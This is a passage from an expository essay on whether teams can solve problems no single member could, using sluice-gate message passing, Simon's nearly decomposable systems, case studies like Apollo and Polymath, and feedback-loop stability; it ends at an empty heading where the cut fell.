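Each gate has a keeper who knows only the stretches next to it. The highest values are 4, 5 and 6, but no plan achieves all three, because 4 requires gate 2 to be open and 5 requires it to be shut. The keepers can find the best plan as follows.

1. Keeper 1 works out the best value of the first stretch for each setting of gate 2. It is 4 if gate 2 is open (with gate 1 open) and 3 if gate 2 is shut (with gate 1 shut). Keeper 1 passes these two numbers to keeper 2.
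2. Keeper 2 adds them to the values of the second stretch. If gate 3 is open, opening gate 2 gives $4+1=5$ and shutting it gives $3+5=8$. If gate 3 is shut, the totals are $4+0=4$ and $3+2=5$. Keeper 2 passes on the better total in each case, which is 8 for open and 5 for shut.
3. Keeper 3 does the same. If gate 4 is open, the totals are $8+0=8$ and $5+6=11$. If it is shut, they are $8+2=10$ and $5+1=6$. Keeper 3 passes on 11 for open and 10 for shut.
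4. Keeper 4 opens the gate, because 11 is more than 10, and tells keeper 3. Keeper 3 got the 11 by shutting gate 3, so shuts it and tells keeper 2, who shuts gate 2 for the same reason. Keeper 1 then shuts gate 1.

The plan is worth $3+2+6=11$, more than any of the other fifteen plans. Keeper 1 gives up the 4 available from the first stretch and never learns how much this gains downstream.

The method works because, once gate 2 is set, nothing downstream affects which setting of gate 1 is better. Keeper 1 can therefore discard the worse option for good. If $m_i(x_{i+1})$ is the message that keeper $i$ sends downstream, then

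$$m_i(x_{i+1}) = \max_{x_i}\left[m_{i-1}(x_i) + f_{i,i+1}(x_i, x_{i+1})\right],$$

where $m_0$ is zero because keeper 1 receives no message. Computer scientists call this dynamic programming. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) illustrates it with a chain of four agents, removing one agent at a time and then recovering their best actions in reverse order.

Ten gates with three settings each allow $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible plans. The nine stretches have nine link values each, 81 in total, and the keepers use each value once on the way down. Each message contains three numbers, and no keeper has to relate more than two gates. An eleventh gate would triple the number of plans but add only nine link values.

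The river can also have tributaries. A keeper where two streams meet adds up the messages from both before passing anything on. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) explains that in a network that branches but never rejoins (a tree), each message gives the best result the sender's whole branch can achieve for each choice the receiver might make. If everyone sends messages at the same time, the number of rounds needed is at most the length of the longest path through the network, according to *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

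A team can do badly if its members don't exchange messages. Gupta and colleagues give the example of five drones, exactly two of which must climb to relay a signal. If each climbs with probability 0.4, independently of the others, exactly two will climb only about 35% of the time, and no other shared probability does better. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a limit on drones that act independently, but it applies only if all five follow the same random rule. Drones with roles assigned in advance, two to climb and three to stay down, would succeed every time without exchanging messages.

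### Networks that join up

Suppose a canal now connects gate 10 to gate 1. Keeper 1 can no longer discard an option after looking at only the first stretch, because gate 1 also affects the canal at the other end. The keepers can still find the best plan, but each message now has to cover every combination of gate 1 and the next gate, which means nine numbers where three used to be enough. Most keepers have to relate three gates at once. (A ring of pairs like this need not be a feedback loop, in which influences travel round and return to where they began. Feedback loops raise a separate problem.)

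Petcu and Faltings (2005), in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, extended the method from trees to networks of any shape. Their agents arrange themselves in a tree-like order, pass totals up it, and then pass decisions back down. The number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but the messages can become too large. Their size depends on the network's induced width, which is roughly the number of other parts an agent has to keep track of when it passes on a result. The width is one for a chain and two for a ring. If each part has $d$ settings and the width is $w$, the largest message has on the order of $d^w$ entries (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016, *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*).

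If every part of the twenty-part lake interacts with every other, the width is 19. One agent would have to consider all twenty parts together, which the team wanted to avoid, and then send a message with $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ entries. If Halford is right about the four-variable limit, human keepers could use this method on networks with a width of up to about three, where each keeper would have to relate at most four parts.

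For arbitrary networks of pairs, finding the best state is NP-hard, as Fioretto and colleagues note. This means that no known method solves every case without the time needed growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An example is dividing wedding guests between two tables so that as few feuding pairs as possible sit together. The problem involves only pairs, and anyone can count the feuds in a given seating plan, but with hundreds of guests, finding the best plan may be hopeless. *Accelerated Message Passing for Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* adds that even when each part has just two settings, getting close to the best answer can be NP-hard.

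Exceptions include networks of low width, such as trees. *On MAP Inference by MWSS on Perfect Graphs* (2013) describes another exception, networks of two-setting parts in which every pair favours agreement. For example, if the wedding guests have only friends they want to sit with, and perhaps a favourite table, a computer can find the best seating plan efficiently however many friendships there are.

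Teams can also settle for a good answer, even if it may not be the best. They can pass messages round the rings anyway. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* says this may work well in practice but is no longer guaranteed to give the right answer. Fioretto and colleagues describe another option, which is to ignore enough links to turn the network into a tree, solve that exactly, and calculate a limit on how far the result can be from the best one.

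These difficulties give little support to the best-member limit. A single genius would face the same search, so NP-hardness restricts individuals as well as teams. The lake managers also may not need to find the best of a million states. If they can afford only a dozen plans, they can use the tables to forecast each one and choose the best.

### Why many systems come in blocks

Dividing a system is much easier if most of its parts hardly affect one another. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that this is true of many real systems. He called a system nearly decomposable if it consists of blocks whose parts interact strongly with one another but only weakly with parts of other blocks.

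His example is a well-insulated building. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and another has two at 20 and 10. After a few hours, both cubicles in the first room will be at about 25 degrees and both in the second at about 15. After several days, the whole building will be at about 20.

Someone forecasting the next few hours in the first room can ignore the second room. To forecast the next few days, they need only one temperature from each room, because the differences between cubicles will have disappeared by then. Simon claims more generally that each block of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through overall quantities, such as a room's average temperature.

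This gives a team a natural way to divide its work. If the lake's twenty parts form five blocks of four, there are thirty pairs within blocks and ten pairs of blocks, so the team has forty relationships to study instead of 190. One person might even be able to study a whole block, including any joint effects among its four parts.

Simon thought such systems were common. The bonds within a molecule are usually much stronger than the forces between molecules. People in an organisation deal mostly with their own department. The price of a good depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few other goods and on a few overall figures, such as the average price level. Simon's "empty world hypothesis" was that most things are only weakly connected with most other things.

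He also noticed that consumption has strong links with most of the economy, since consumers buy from most industries, so it doesn't fit neatly into one block. Water temperature might be similar in the lake, since it affects the algae, the weeds, the oxygen and the fish. The managers could make one set of tables for warm water and another for cold, but that would double the number of entries, and everyone would have to consider temperature along with their own pair. With five such parts, each high or low, they would need 32 sets of tables.

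### Watches and safes

To explain why systems with blocks are common, Simon tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, only the unit he is working on falls apart.

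Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted by a call while adding a part. Hora must complete 111 units per watch, but he usually finishes a unit without interruption. Tempus needs an uninterrupted run of 1,000 parts, which he achieves about 44 times in a million attempts. Simon's rough estimate is that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand.

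Simon applies the parable to evolution. Complex systems can form from simple ones much faster if there are stable forms in between, so the complex systems we see will tend to be made of blocks. He warns against taking the figures seriously, because his assumptions about how the pieces come together are unrealistic.

The parable supports the case for teams indirectly, by suggesting why the world might contain many systems that a team could divide. Hora works alone, and his advantage over Tempus is speed, since Tempus could eventually make any watch that Hora can.

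Simon's example of a safe is closer to a team's problem. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts. Ten burglars with a dial each would need about fifty attempts apiece. But if there are no clicks, giving each burglar a dial doesn't help, because no burglar can tell whether their dial is right until all the others are.

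The people studying pairs in the lake also need something like a click, so that whoever studies weeds and fertiliser can find out whether that table is right before anyone understands the whole lake. Small ponds might make this possible. Without them, the team might have to wait for a forecast about the trout to fail, and even then it wouldn't know which of the 190 tables was wrong.

Simon says that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable into blocks, though he thinks such systems are far from rare in nature. He also says that if important systems exist that aren't made of blocks, people may have failed to notice or understand them, because analysing them could exceed "our capacities of memory or computation". Most of the systems we understand well would then be made of blocks even if most systems in the world weren't. He thinks evolution is at least half of the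 reason why the systems we know are made of blocks, but leaves open how much our limited ability to analyse other systems contributes.

### A possible exception to the limit

The best-member limit is a claim about every group and every problem, so one exception would refute it. The ten sluice gates may be one. The keepers find the best of 59,049 plans, although each knows about at most two stretches of river and never relates more than two gates. If no keeper could have found that plan alone, the group has solved a harder problem than its best member could. This would be an existence proof, which shows that something is possible but not that it is common.

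The proof assumes that the effects are pairwise and add up. To find the best state exactly, the team also needs a network that is a chain, a tree or something nearly as simple, or one of the special cases that computers can solve efficiently. The keepers have to get their own tables right and pass on the correct totals. The proof also assumes that no keeper could have done the whole job alone. A defender of the limit will dispute this, since a patient keeper with a notebook could walk along the river and do every step in turn.

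If the first three conditions hold, a team can find an answer that depends on every part of a system without any member considering every part at once. Whether they hold for the lake depends on how its parts interact. If temperature, weeds and oxygen together determine how fertiliser affects the trout, the managers could fill in all 190 tables correctly and still get the forecast wrong.

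## Could one person with paper and enough time do the same?

Working alone, a patient keeper could find the best plan for the sluice gates by writing each message in a notebook instead of passing it on. One person could study the lake's 190 pairs in the same way. At a minute per table entry, this would take her 12 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 76 minutes for ten people. By playing each role in turn, one person can do the work of any team whose members communicate in writing, as long as she is able to do every step.

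If this is right, the lake team is faster than its best member but can't solve any problem that member couldn't solve alone with unlimited time. The team might also know more if its members were specialists, but filling in simple tables takes little expertise.

But this objection contradicts the main argument for the best-member limit, which was that an idea too big for any member to hold in mind is too big for the team. The person with the notebook reaches an answer that is too big for anyone to hold in mind, including her. So if the objection is right, a small working memory doesn't stop people from analysing large systems, and the limit needs a different argument.

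With unlimited time, anyone can also solve any puzzle whose possible answers they can list and whose right answer they can recognise. A burglar trying one combination a second on Simon's safe, with no clicks to help, would need about 1.6 trillion years on average, more than a hundred times the age of the universe, but would eventually open it. On such puzzles, the worst member of a group would do as well as the best, so there would be no reason to say that the best member sets the limit. For any of these puzzles to count as hard, both the person and the team need a time limit, and a human lifetime is a natural choice.

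### When the work takes too long

A minute per entry is optimistic. If the managers have to watch the lake through a season to learn how weeds and fertiliser interact, one pair might take three months. One person would then need $190 \times 3 = 570$ months, or 47.5 years. Someone who started at 25 would finish at 72, and a larger system would take longer than a working life.

| Parts | Pairs | One person | Ten people |
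|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 47.5 years | 4.75 years |
| 30 | 435 | 109 years | 11 years |
| 50 | 1,225 | 306 years | 31 years |

Physicists already do work on this scale. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes a 99-author report of an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then divided into five groups to analyse the results, and one group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. That adds up to about 160 person-years, not counting the rest of the analysis. Hardwig adds that even someone who lived long enough to do it all would have no reason to try, because the results would be obsolete long before they were finished. William Bugg, one of the 99, expected another group to have a much better technique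 within three years.

An obsolete measurement may still be correct. A forecast for the lake could be plain wrong if the lake changes while someone is studying it. Suppose each finding stays accurate for $T$ years and each person studies $r$ pairs a year. A team of $n$ people can then keep at most

$$n \times r \times T$$

pairs up to date. With four pairs a year and findings that last ten years, one person can keep up with 40 of the 190 pairs. By the time she has studied the last pair, most of her notebook is out of date, and this would still be true if she lived for ever. Five people could keep up with 200 pairs, enough for the whole lake.

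The test of giving the best member unlimited time fails here because the lake keeps changing while they work. The team's advantage is still only speed, since someone who worked five times as fast could manage alone. But nobody on the team works that fast, and extra years don't help, so the team can reach a result that no member could reach alone, however long they tried.

Navigators have the same problem over minutes instead of years. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navy team works out a ship's position near land. Some members sight landmarks and report their bearings, another writes the bearings down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is roughly where the lines cross. In open water one person can do all these jobs in turn, but near land that may be too slow. At 10 knots a ship travels about 300 metres a minute, so a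 navigator who took four minutes would find out where the ship had been more than a kilometre ago. (She could correct for the movement, but only as well as she knew the speed and the currents.)

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a notebook

The notebook objection also assumes that one person can do every step. *Cesar Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks* (Zuckerman, 2011) reports a talk by Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economic growth. He asked whether someone with a bad dental infection would rather have a good article on root canal surgery or a dentist. A notebook can contain the article, but the patient would still want the dentist. Hidalgo uses the word "personbyte" for the amount of knowledge one person can have. Making a modern product takes many personbytes, so it requires many people who are in contact with one another.

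In *When knowledge is the limiting factor*, the software developer Jessitron applies the idea to programming, arguing that many software teams are limited less by how much work they can do than by how much they can know. Programmers can split a large system into small ones that are each easy to understand, but then someone has to understand how the small ones fit together, which may again be too much for one person. Jessitron suggests that the whole team work on one change at a time, taking turns to type, so that everybody's knowledge is available for it. This makes sense if a lack of knowledge is holding the team up, though it is a slow way to produce code if the limit is typing.

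Suppose each of the lake's twenty parts takes four years to learn. One person who learned them all before studying any pair would train for eighty years. A team member who studies one pair needs only eight years to learn the two parts involved, and all the members can train at the same time.

Some people may also be unable to learn some subjects at all. Hardwig, who struggled with calculus as a student, suspects that he could never acquire the evidence for relativity, however much time and effort he spent. The best fish biologist on the team may be equally unable to learn chemistry. The team then resembles the groups in Lorge and Solomon's second model, in which some members can do only one stage of a puzzle and others only another.

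A forecast for the trout may depend on all twenty subjects, whereas each hospital patient usually needs only some of the staff's knowledge. The trout example may therefore go beyond the point, which a defender might say everyone already accepted, that groups know more than individuals. In the rough test, we imagine giving the best member everything the colleagues know. If acquiring that knowledge would take eighty years, or a talent the best member lacks, then no one on the actual team could solve the problem working alone.

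### Different strategies or more of the same?

So far the team has used the same method as the person with the notebook, but with more people and more training. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* that groups can also solve problems in ways that individuals can't. They compare individual animals with groups on four resources: information from the senses, memory and other internal states, ways of processing information, and possible actions. A group has more of each, but its members have to spend time and energy communicating, they can exchange only so much information, and one animal can't directly process what another remembers.

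Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the number of states a group can be in grows exponentially with its size. If each pigeon can remember any one of ten routes home, three pigeons have $10^3 = 1{,}000$ possible combinations of memories. But together they remember at most three routes, so the amount the group can remember grows only in proportion to its size.

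The better evidence for different strategies comes from golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water. A shoal finds dark water much more effectively than a single fish does. Each fish senses only the light at its own position and swims faster in brighter water, while staying close to the others. When one side of the shoal is in brighter water, that side moves faster, and the whole shoal turns towards the dark. No fish needs to know which direction is darker, and researchers have reproduced the behaviour in simulated fish without that knowledge.

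This is a different strategy, and no member carries it out alone. But a fish that could record its measurements could measure the light in one place, swim a little way, measure it again and head for the darker spot, as long as the shadows stayed still. Pilgrim and colleagues leave external memory, such as ants' scent trails, out of their main comparison, but say it can help individuals as well as groups. Their cases therefore show that groups can use strategies their members don't have, but don't rule out that one person with paper could reach the same answer another way.

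A group's strategy works better than an individual's on some problems and worse on others. When an ant colony needs a new nest, scouts recruit others to promising sites until enough ants gather at one for the colony to choose it. Colonies do better than single ants when two sites are hard to tell apart. They also resist decoys, which are extra options that lead single ants to choose irrationally. Single ants do better when the choice is easy, because a colony can amplify a scout's early mistake.

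Pilgrim and colleagues also speculate that a group might reason about alternatives even if each member can represent only one, with some members holding one possibility and the rest another. If this happens, it would be a striking way for a group of simple animals to outdo its members, but it would matter less for people, who can write both possibilities down. Paper can't replace members who have to act in several places at once, such as animals hunting prey that none of them could catch alone. But that is a limit on what one body can do, so it doesn't affect our managers, who want an analysis of the lake.

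### Who understands the answer?

Suppose the team finishes its tables and predicts that halving fertiliser will add 200 trout to the lake. Any member can understand the prediction, but perhaps nobody can explain all the evidence for it. It's then unclear whether the team has understood the lake or just produced a number.

Nielsen (2008), in *Science beyond individual understanding*, notes that when Edwin Hubble discovered in the 1920s that the universe was expanding, he needed an advanced telescope, equipment for analysing light and Einstein's special theory of relativity, all of which one dedicated person could master. Nielsen thinks one person can no longer master everything behind some results, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of an important family of mathematical objects. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof between 1955 and 1983, in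 roughly 500 journal articles. Another example is the work of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Nielsen predicted that if physicists there found the Higgs particle, as they did in 2012, nobody would be able to say "I understand how we discovered this" as Hubble could have.

Many physicists know what the Higgs particle is, but he is asking who understands the justification for believing in it. He doesn't require anyone to know the routine details. Nobody has memorised the whole human genome, for example, but some people understand every technique for reading it. He also doesn't count the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, as beyond one person's understanding. The computer checked more cases than people could check by hand, but mathematicians who know the proof regard that part as routine. The collider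 and the finite simple groups are different because they involve too many separate deep ideas for one person to understand.

By this standard, whether one manager can understand the lake forecast depends on how the 190 tables are produced. If they all come from the same simple method, the manager can understand the forecast by understanding that method, just as mathematicians understand the four-colour proof. If they depend on separate difficult ideas from chemistry, fish biology, the physics of currents and other fields, the forecast is more like a result from the collider.

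Hardwig asks whether anyone knows the answer in such a case. Suppose one ecologist has shown how fertiliser affects algae and another how algae affect oxygen. A third, who has checked neither result, accepts both and works out what less fertiliser will do to the oxygen. A fourth takes the third's answer on trust. Hardwig says we must accept one of two views. Either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding what they know, or the community knows the answer although no member does. He thinks the second may be easier to accept, because it keeps the idea that a knower must understand the evidence. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, defend the view that a group can know something none of its members knows.

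Whichever option we choose, the trout forecast is the same and equally hard to check. Nielsen worries that the usual checks, which work well when an experiment is cheap and one scientist can explain it to another, work less well when nobody fully understands how the work was done. Many mistakes in the finite simple groups proof were small, but at least one gap was serious. The attempted repair took a 1,300-page supplement, and Nielsen notes that only some people think it closed the gap.

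### Did anyone understand Apollo?

Some people doubt that large projects can work unless somebody has a picture of the whole. They argued about this on LessWrong after Raymond Arnold's post *You Get About Five Words*, which claims that the more people you want to coordinate, the less detail you can convey to them. A close colleague can absorb millions of words from you in a year, but with thousands of people you get about five. (Arnold says that he made up his numbers or took them from sketchy sources.)

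A critic replied that nobody could have run the Apollo moon programme on five-word commands, and that some participants must have shared detailed models of it. Arnold agreed that a few did, but guessed that fewer than 100 people, and probably closer to ten, had anything like a full model, and that even they relied on chunks. The designers might have known how the pieces fitted together but only the inputs and outputs of each one, while the astronauts knew how to use the spacecraft but couldn't have built it. He was willing to bet about $50 that the number was small, but he had no figures from the project.

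George Low, who managed the development of the Apollo spacecraft, explains in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that the engineers kept connections between complicated pieces of hardware to a minimum so that two organisations could work fairly independently. Only about 100 wires linked the rocket to the spacecraft, so "a single man can fully understand this interface" and deal with the effects of a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he thought, the job would probably have needed a hundred or perhaps a thousand times as many people. He doesn't say where these figures come from, but ten times as many wires make about a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many sets of three.

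Low also chaired a board that considered 1,697 proposed changes in about two years, including a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's pen. Experts in engineering, flight operations, medicine and other fields contributed, and Low made the final decisions. In *The Spaceships*, he recalls that after 27 months he had "come to know and understand" both spacecraft.

According to Smithsonian Magazine, 400,000 people worked on Apollo. Low plainly couldn't have done their work with a notebook, and his claim to understand two spacecraft doesn't mean he could have made every component in them or the rocket that launched them. His account suggests that one person can understand a simplified version of much of a project that is far too large for one person to carry out, but it doesn't prove that the project needed such a person. Apollo's engineers also had an advantage over the lake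 managers because they could decide how many wires to use, while nobody can decide how many things algae affect.

### A record that anyone can read

The Polymath Project shows how one person can still understand work done by a group. In January 2009 the mathematician Tim Gowers described a difficult unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. According to Michael Nielsen, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's forum post *Hack Away at the Edges*, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments over the next 37 days. By then Gowers was confident that they had solved a harder problem that included the original as a special case.

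The comments are still available and total more than 170,000 words. At 250 words a minute, someone could read them in about eleven hours, though even an expert would need far longer to follow the mathematics. One person can therefore trace the whole argument, including the wrong turns. Nielsen thinks nobody can do this for the finite simple groups.

This also makes Polymath weak evidence against the notebook objection. Gowers said the process was to normal research "as driving is to pushing a car", which compares speed and effort. A participant who commented on Muehlhauser's post thought the talent of Gowers and Terence Tao, another leading mathematician who joined in, had been critical. Gowers contributed more of the numbered steps than anyone else, and later projects without a strong central mathematician had trouble finishing. We don't know whether Gowers or Tao would have solved the problem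 alone with another year or two.

### How much of this is about words?

The two sides may disagree only about what "could" means. If it means "could with unlimited time and training", the person with the notebook matches the team on every system that stays the same, provided she is able to learn all the skills. If it means "could within a working life", a team can outdo every member when the pairs would take one person longer than that to study. No experiment can settle which meaning to use. Whether a community knows something is also partly a question of what "knows" means, since two people can disagree about it while agreeing on who did each piece of work and who can explain that work.

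How long a pair takes to study, how quickly the findings go out of date and how much training they require are questions of fact, and the answers vary from one system to another. Researchers could also test whether a team needs someone with a simplified picture of the whole by giving the same problem to teams with and without such a person, planting a mistake in one of the tables and seeing which teams notice. Apollo had Low, and Polymath had Gowers and Tao, so neither project shows how a team would manage without such a person.

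## Feedback loops and joint effects: where knowing every pair is not enough

Even if the lake managers fill in all 190 tables correctly, their forecast for the trout can go wrong in two ways. First, temperature, weeds and oxygen may have a joint effect on the trout, which is an effect of three or more parts together that does not appear in any pair. Second, when the parts affect one another only in pairs, those influences may still form a feedback loop.

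In both cases the team has studied every pair and still can't predict what the lake will do, so the two problems are easy to confuse. But a joint effect is missing from the pair tables, so no way of combining them will recover it. The behaviour of a feedback loop does follow from what the team knows about the pairs, but is hard to work out.

### A lamp with three switches

A lamp lights when an odd number of its three switches is up.

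| Switches up | Lamp |
|---|---|
| None | Off |
| Any one | On |
| Any two | Off |
| All three | On |

Suppose someone repeatedly sets each of the three switches by tossing a coin, while six observers each record a different pair from the three switches and the lamp. The observers who compare two switches find no association, because the coin tosses are independent. Those who compare a switch with the lamp also find none, because the lamp is on in two of the four equally likely cases whether that switch is up or down. All six tables are correct, but none of them shows that the three switches together completely determine whether the lamp is on.

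Even someone who watched two switches and the lamp would see no pattern, because the lamp also depends on the third switch. To find the rule by watching, somebody has to consider all four things together, which is about as many as Halford's participants could manage.

The managers' method for combining pairs fails here too. Count a lit lamp as 1 and an unlit one as 0, and start with every switch down. Raising any one switch adds 1. Raising any two leaves the lamp off, so each pair has an interaction of $0-2=-2$. The forecast for raising all three is

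$$0 + (1+1+1) + (-2-2-2) = -3,$$

but the right answer is 1. Nobody would believe in minus three lamps, so the team would know it had made a mistake. A forecast of 1,300 trout when the right figure is 1,700 would look perfectly reasonable.

Someone who can flip the switches could probably discover the lamp's rule in a few minutes, because flipping any one switch always changes the lamp, whatever the positions of the others. Once the team knows the rule, it can predict a lamp with a hundred switches if each person passes only one word to the next, "odd" or "even", for the number of raised switches so far. The hard part is discovering the joint effect, and the managers would struggle to do that because they can't hold eighteen parts of a lake constant while they change the other two.

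The team could study larger sets of parts. Twenty parts form 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. If each set takes one person three months to study, as each pair did, the sets of three would take 285 person-years and the sets of four about 1,211, compared with 47.5 for the pairs. A hundred people could study all the sets of three in about three years. But most people couldn't hold a joint effect of six parts in mind, and there are 38,760 sets of six to search.

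How much this matters depends on how common large joint effects are, and the lamp is an extreme case that somebody would have to build on purpose. In one biological test, knowing the pairs was enough. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* describes feeding tiny worms all twenty possible trios of six kinds of bacteria. How the bacteria had fared in pairs predicted the mixtures that formed in the worms' guts, but how each had fared alone did not. That is encouraging for the team, but the result may not hold for a lake with twenty parts, since the test combined only three species at a time.

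*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* examines whether this kind of prediction still works as the number of species grows, and whether two species that can't live together as a pair are really incompatible. Rock, paper, scissors shows why they might not be. Suppose species A drives out B, B drives out C, and C drives out A. In tests of each pair, no two species can share a lake. All three together may survive, because whenever A becomes common and threatens B, C does well at A's expense. Each species still affects the others only in pairs, but testing the pairs separately is misleading because it leaves out the loop.

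### One loop and what the team must know about it

Three parts of a system form a ring, and each pushes the next. If left alone, each part returns to its resting level at unit rate, which means that a part 1 above rest falls at a rate of 1 per week. Each part also pushes the next with strength 1.5, so a part 1 above rest raises its neighbour at a rate of 1.5 per week. If $x_i$ is how far part $i$ is from rest, then

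$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + 1.5\,x_{i-1},$$

where part 3 pushes part 1.

Suppose something raises all three parts by 1. Each part then falls at 1 per week but is pushed up at 1.5 per week, so it rises at a net 0.5 per week, and the rise speeds up as the parts get higher. The system's eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. The largest here is +0.5, so the disturbance doubles about every 1.4 weeks.

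If we reverse one link, so that when part 3 is above rest it pushes part 1 down, the eigenvalues become $-2.5$ and $-0.25 \pm 1.3i$. The real part, $-0.25$, is the growth rate, and the imaginary part means the system swings back and forth. A disturbance now dies away, halving about every 2.8 weeks.

Someone who has studied only the link from part 1 to part 2 can't tell which of these will happen, because that link is identical in both systems. The person who studied the reversed link can't tell either, because if another link is also reversed, the two reversals cancel and disturbances grow again. The lake may contain a loop like this, in which algae cloud the water, cloudy water kills weeds, and fewer weeds leave more nutrients for algae. Two of those links are negative, so the loop is positive, and a small increase in algae tends to produce a larger one.

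But no one on the team needs to picture the whole ring. The first analyst writes 1.5 on a note and passes it on. The second multiplies it by 1.5 to get 2.25, and the third gets 3.375. This product of the link strengths is the loop gain. The analysts also keep track of whether the number of reversed links so far is odd or even, as they did with the switches. When the note returns to the first analyst, they learn that the links form a loop.

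If the loop is positive, disturbances die out only when the gain is below 1, so with a gain of 3.375 they grow. If it is negative, the gain can be higher. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) describes the secant criterion, which guarantees that small disturbances die out in a negative loop of $n$ parts if

$$\text{loop gain} < \left(\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)}\right)^n.$$

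For three parts the limit is $2^3 = 8$, so with a gain of 3.375 the ring settles down. Adding a fourth part with the same strength of 1.5 raises the gain to 5.06 and lowers the limit to 4, so the ring becomes unstable, although its links are just like those in the smaller ring. The note therefore has to include the number of parts as well as the gain and its sign.

If the parts return to rest at different rates, each analyst first divides the strength of the push by the return rate of the part receiving it. A gain below the limit still guarantees that the ring settles, but a ring with a gain above the limit may settle too. With that qualification, a team of three people who each understand one link can work out what a single loop will do.

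### A million loops

If ten parts all affect one another, they have only 90 links, counting each direction separately. The number of feedback loops is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{10} \binom{10}{k}(k-1)! = 1{,}112{,}073,$$

because each set of $k$ parts can form $(k-1)!$ different loops. For twenty parts, the number is about $3.5 \times 10^{17}$. Passing a note round each loop is out of the question, and it wouldn't be enough anyway, since loops that share parts affect one another. A positive loop may want to run away while a negative loop through the same part holds it back.

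A team can get round this if the links have fixed strengths. Ten people take one part each. At each step, each person looks up the current levels of the other nine parts, multiplies each level by the strength of that part's link to their own, adds the results and announces their part's new level. This takes 90 multiplications per step, and nobody has to trace a loop. A computer can do the same work almost instantly, or calculate the eigenvalues directly from the 90 strengths. The team may then know that the algae will bloom without anyone knowing which loops are responsible.

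The forecast is also more sensitive to errors than the sum of pair tables. Independent errors partly cancelled when the managers added them up, but a loop feeds each error back into the system. If the strength of each link in the positive ring is 1.6 rather than the estimated 1.5, disturbances grow at 0.6 per week instead of 0.5. After ten weeks they are 2.7 times as large as forecast, though each analyst was wrong by less than 7%.

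Link strengths are also rarely fixed in nature. For example, clouding an already murky lake may do little further harm to the weeds. Suppose no part of our positive ring can push the next at a rate of more than 3 per week, however far it has moved. After a disturbance, all three parts then settle at 3 above rest, where each receives a push of 3 and falls back at the same rate. Near that level, a small change in one part no longer changes its push on the next, so the loop gain has dropped from 3.375 to zero. A team that measured the links near rest would find the higher gain and expect the disturbance to grow for ever.

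*A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* gives an example of a three-part negative feedback loop that returns to rest after a small disturbance but can oscillate indefinitely after a large one. Testing it with only small disturbances would wrongly suggest that it always settles.

The analysts can partly deal with this by recording how strong each link is at every level. Each table gets longer but still involves only two parts. If the effect of murky water on weeds also depends on the temperature, the pair tables are no longer enough, because the loop now contains a joint effect.

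### Why large systems may stop settling down

In 1972 Robert May, later president of the Royal Society, asked whether a large ecosystem is likely to be stable. Since nobody knew all the links in a real one, he considered systems whose links are random. *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* sets out the procedure. Each of $S$ species affects each other species with probability $C$. Where there is an effect, its strength comes from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, so it is as likely to help as to harm. If each species alone would return to rest at unit rate, May found that a large system almost certainly settles after a small disturbance if

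$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1,$$

and almost certainly doesn't if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

Suppose 20 species each affect 30% of the others, and $\sigma = 0.3$. Then $0.3 \times \sqrt{20 \times 0.3}$ is 0.73, so the system is probably stable. With 40 species and links of the same kind, the figure is 1.04, so the system is probably unstable, though this case is borderline because the condition is exact only for very large systems. Someone who studied one pair of species from each system would find no difference between the two pairs.

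Here the team can easily get an answer without tracing any loops. Its analysts can report how many pairs they found linked and how strongly, and somebody can put three summary figures into the formula. This works only if the links resemble random draws, and in a real lake they often don't. If trout eat small fish, for example, the small fish help the trout and the trout harm the small fish.

Meena, Hens and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics*, point out that real networks keep functioning although they often look random and irregular. Presumably something about their structure keeps them stable. A table of how each part responds to every other part near equilibrium contains the information about this stability, but Meena and colleagues say it is hard to extract because the systems are large and varied and their links are nonlinear.

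One possibility, May suggested, is that the links come in blocks. He used earlier computer results for systems of twelve species with 15% of the possible links present. Almost none of the systems were stable when the links were scattered at random, but 35% were stable when the links were confined to three separate blocks of four species. This fits Simon's view that many lasting systems consist of blocks, and it is encouraging for teams. But May's blocks had no links between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much stability would remain if weak links joined them.

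### When rings overlap

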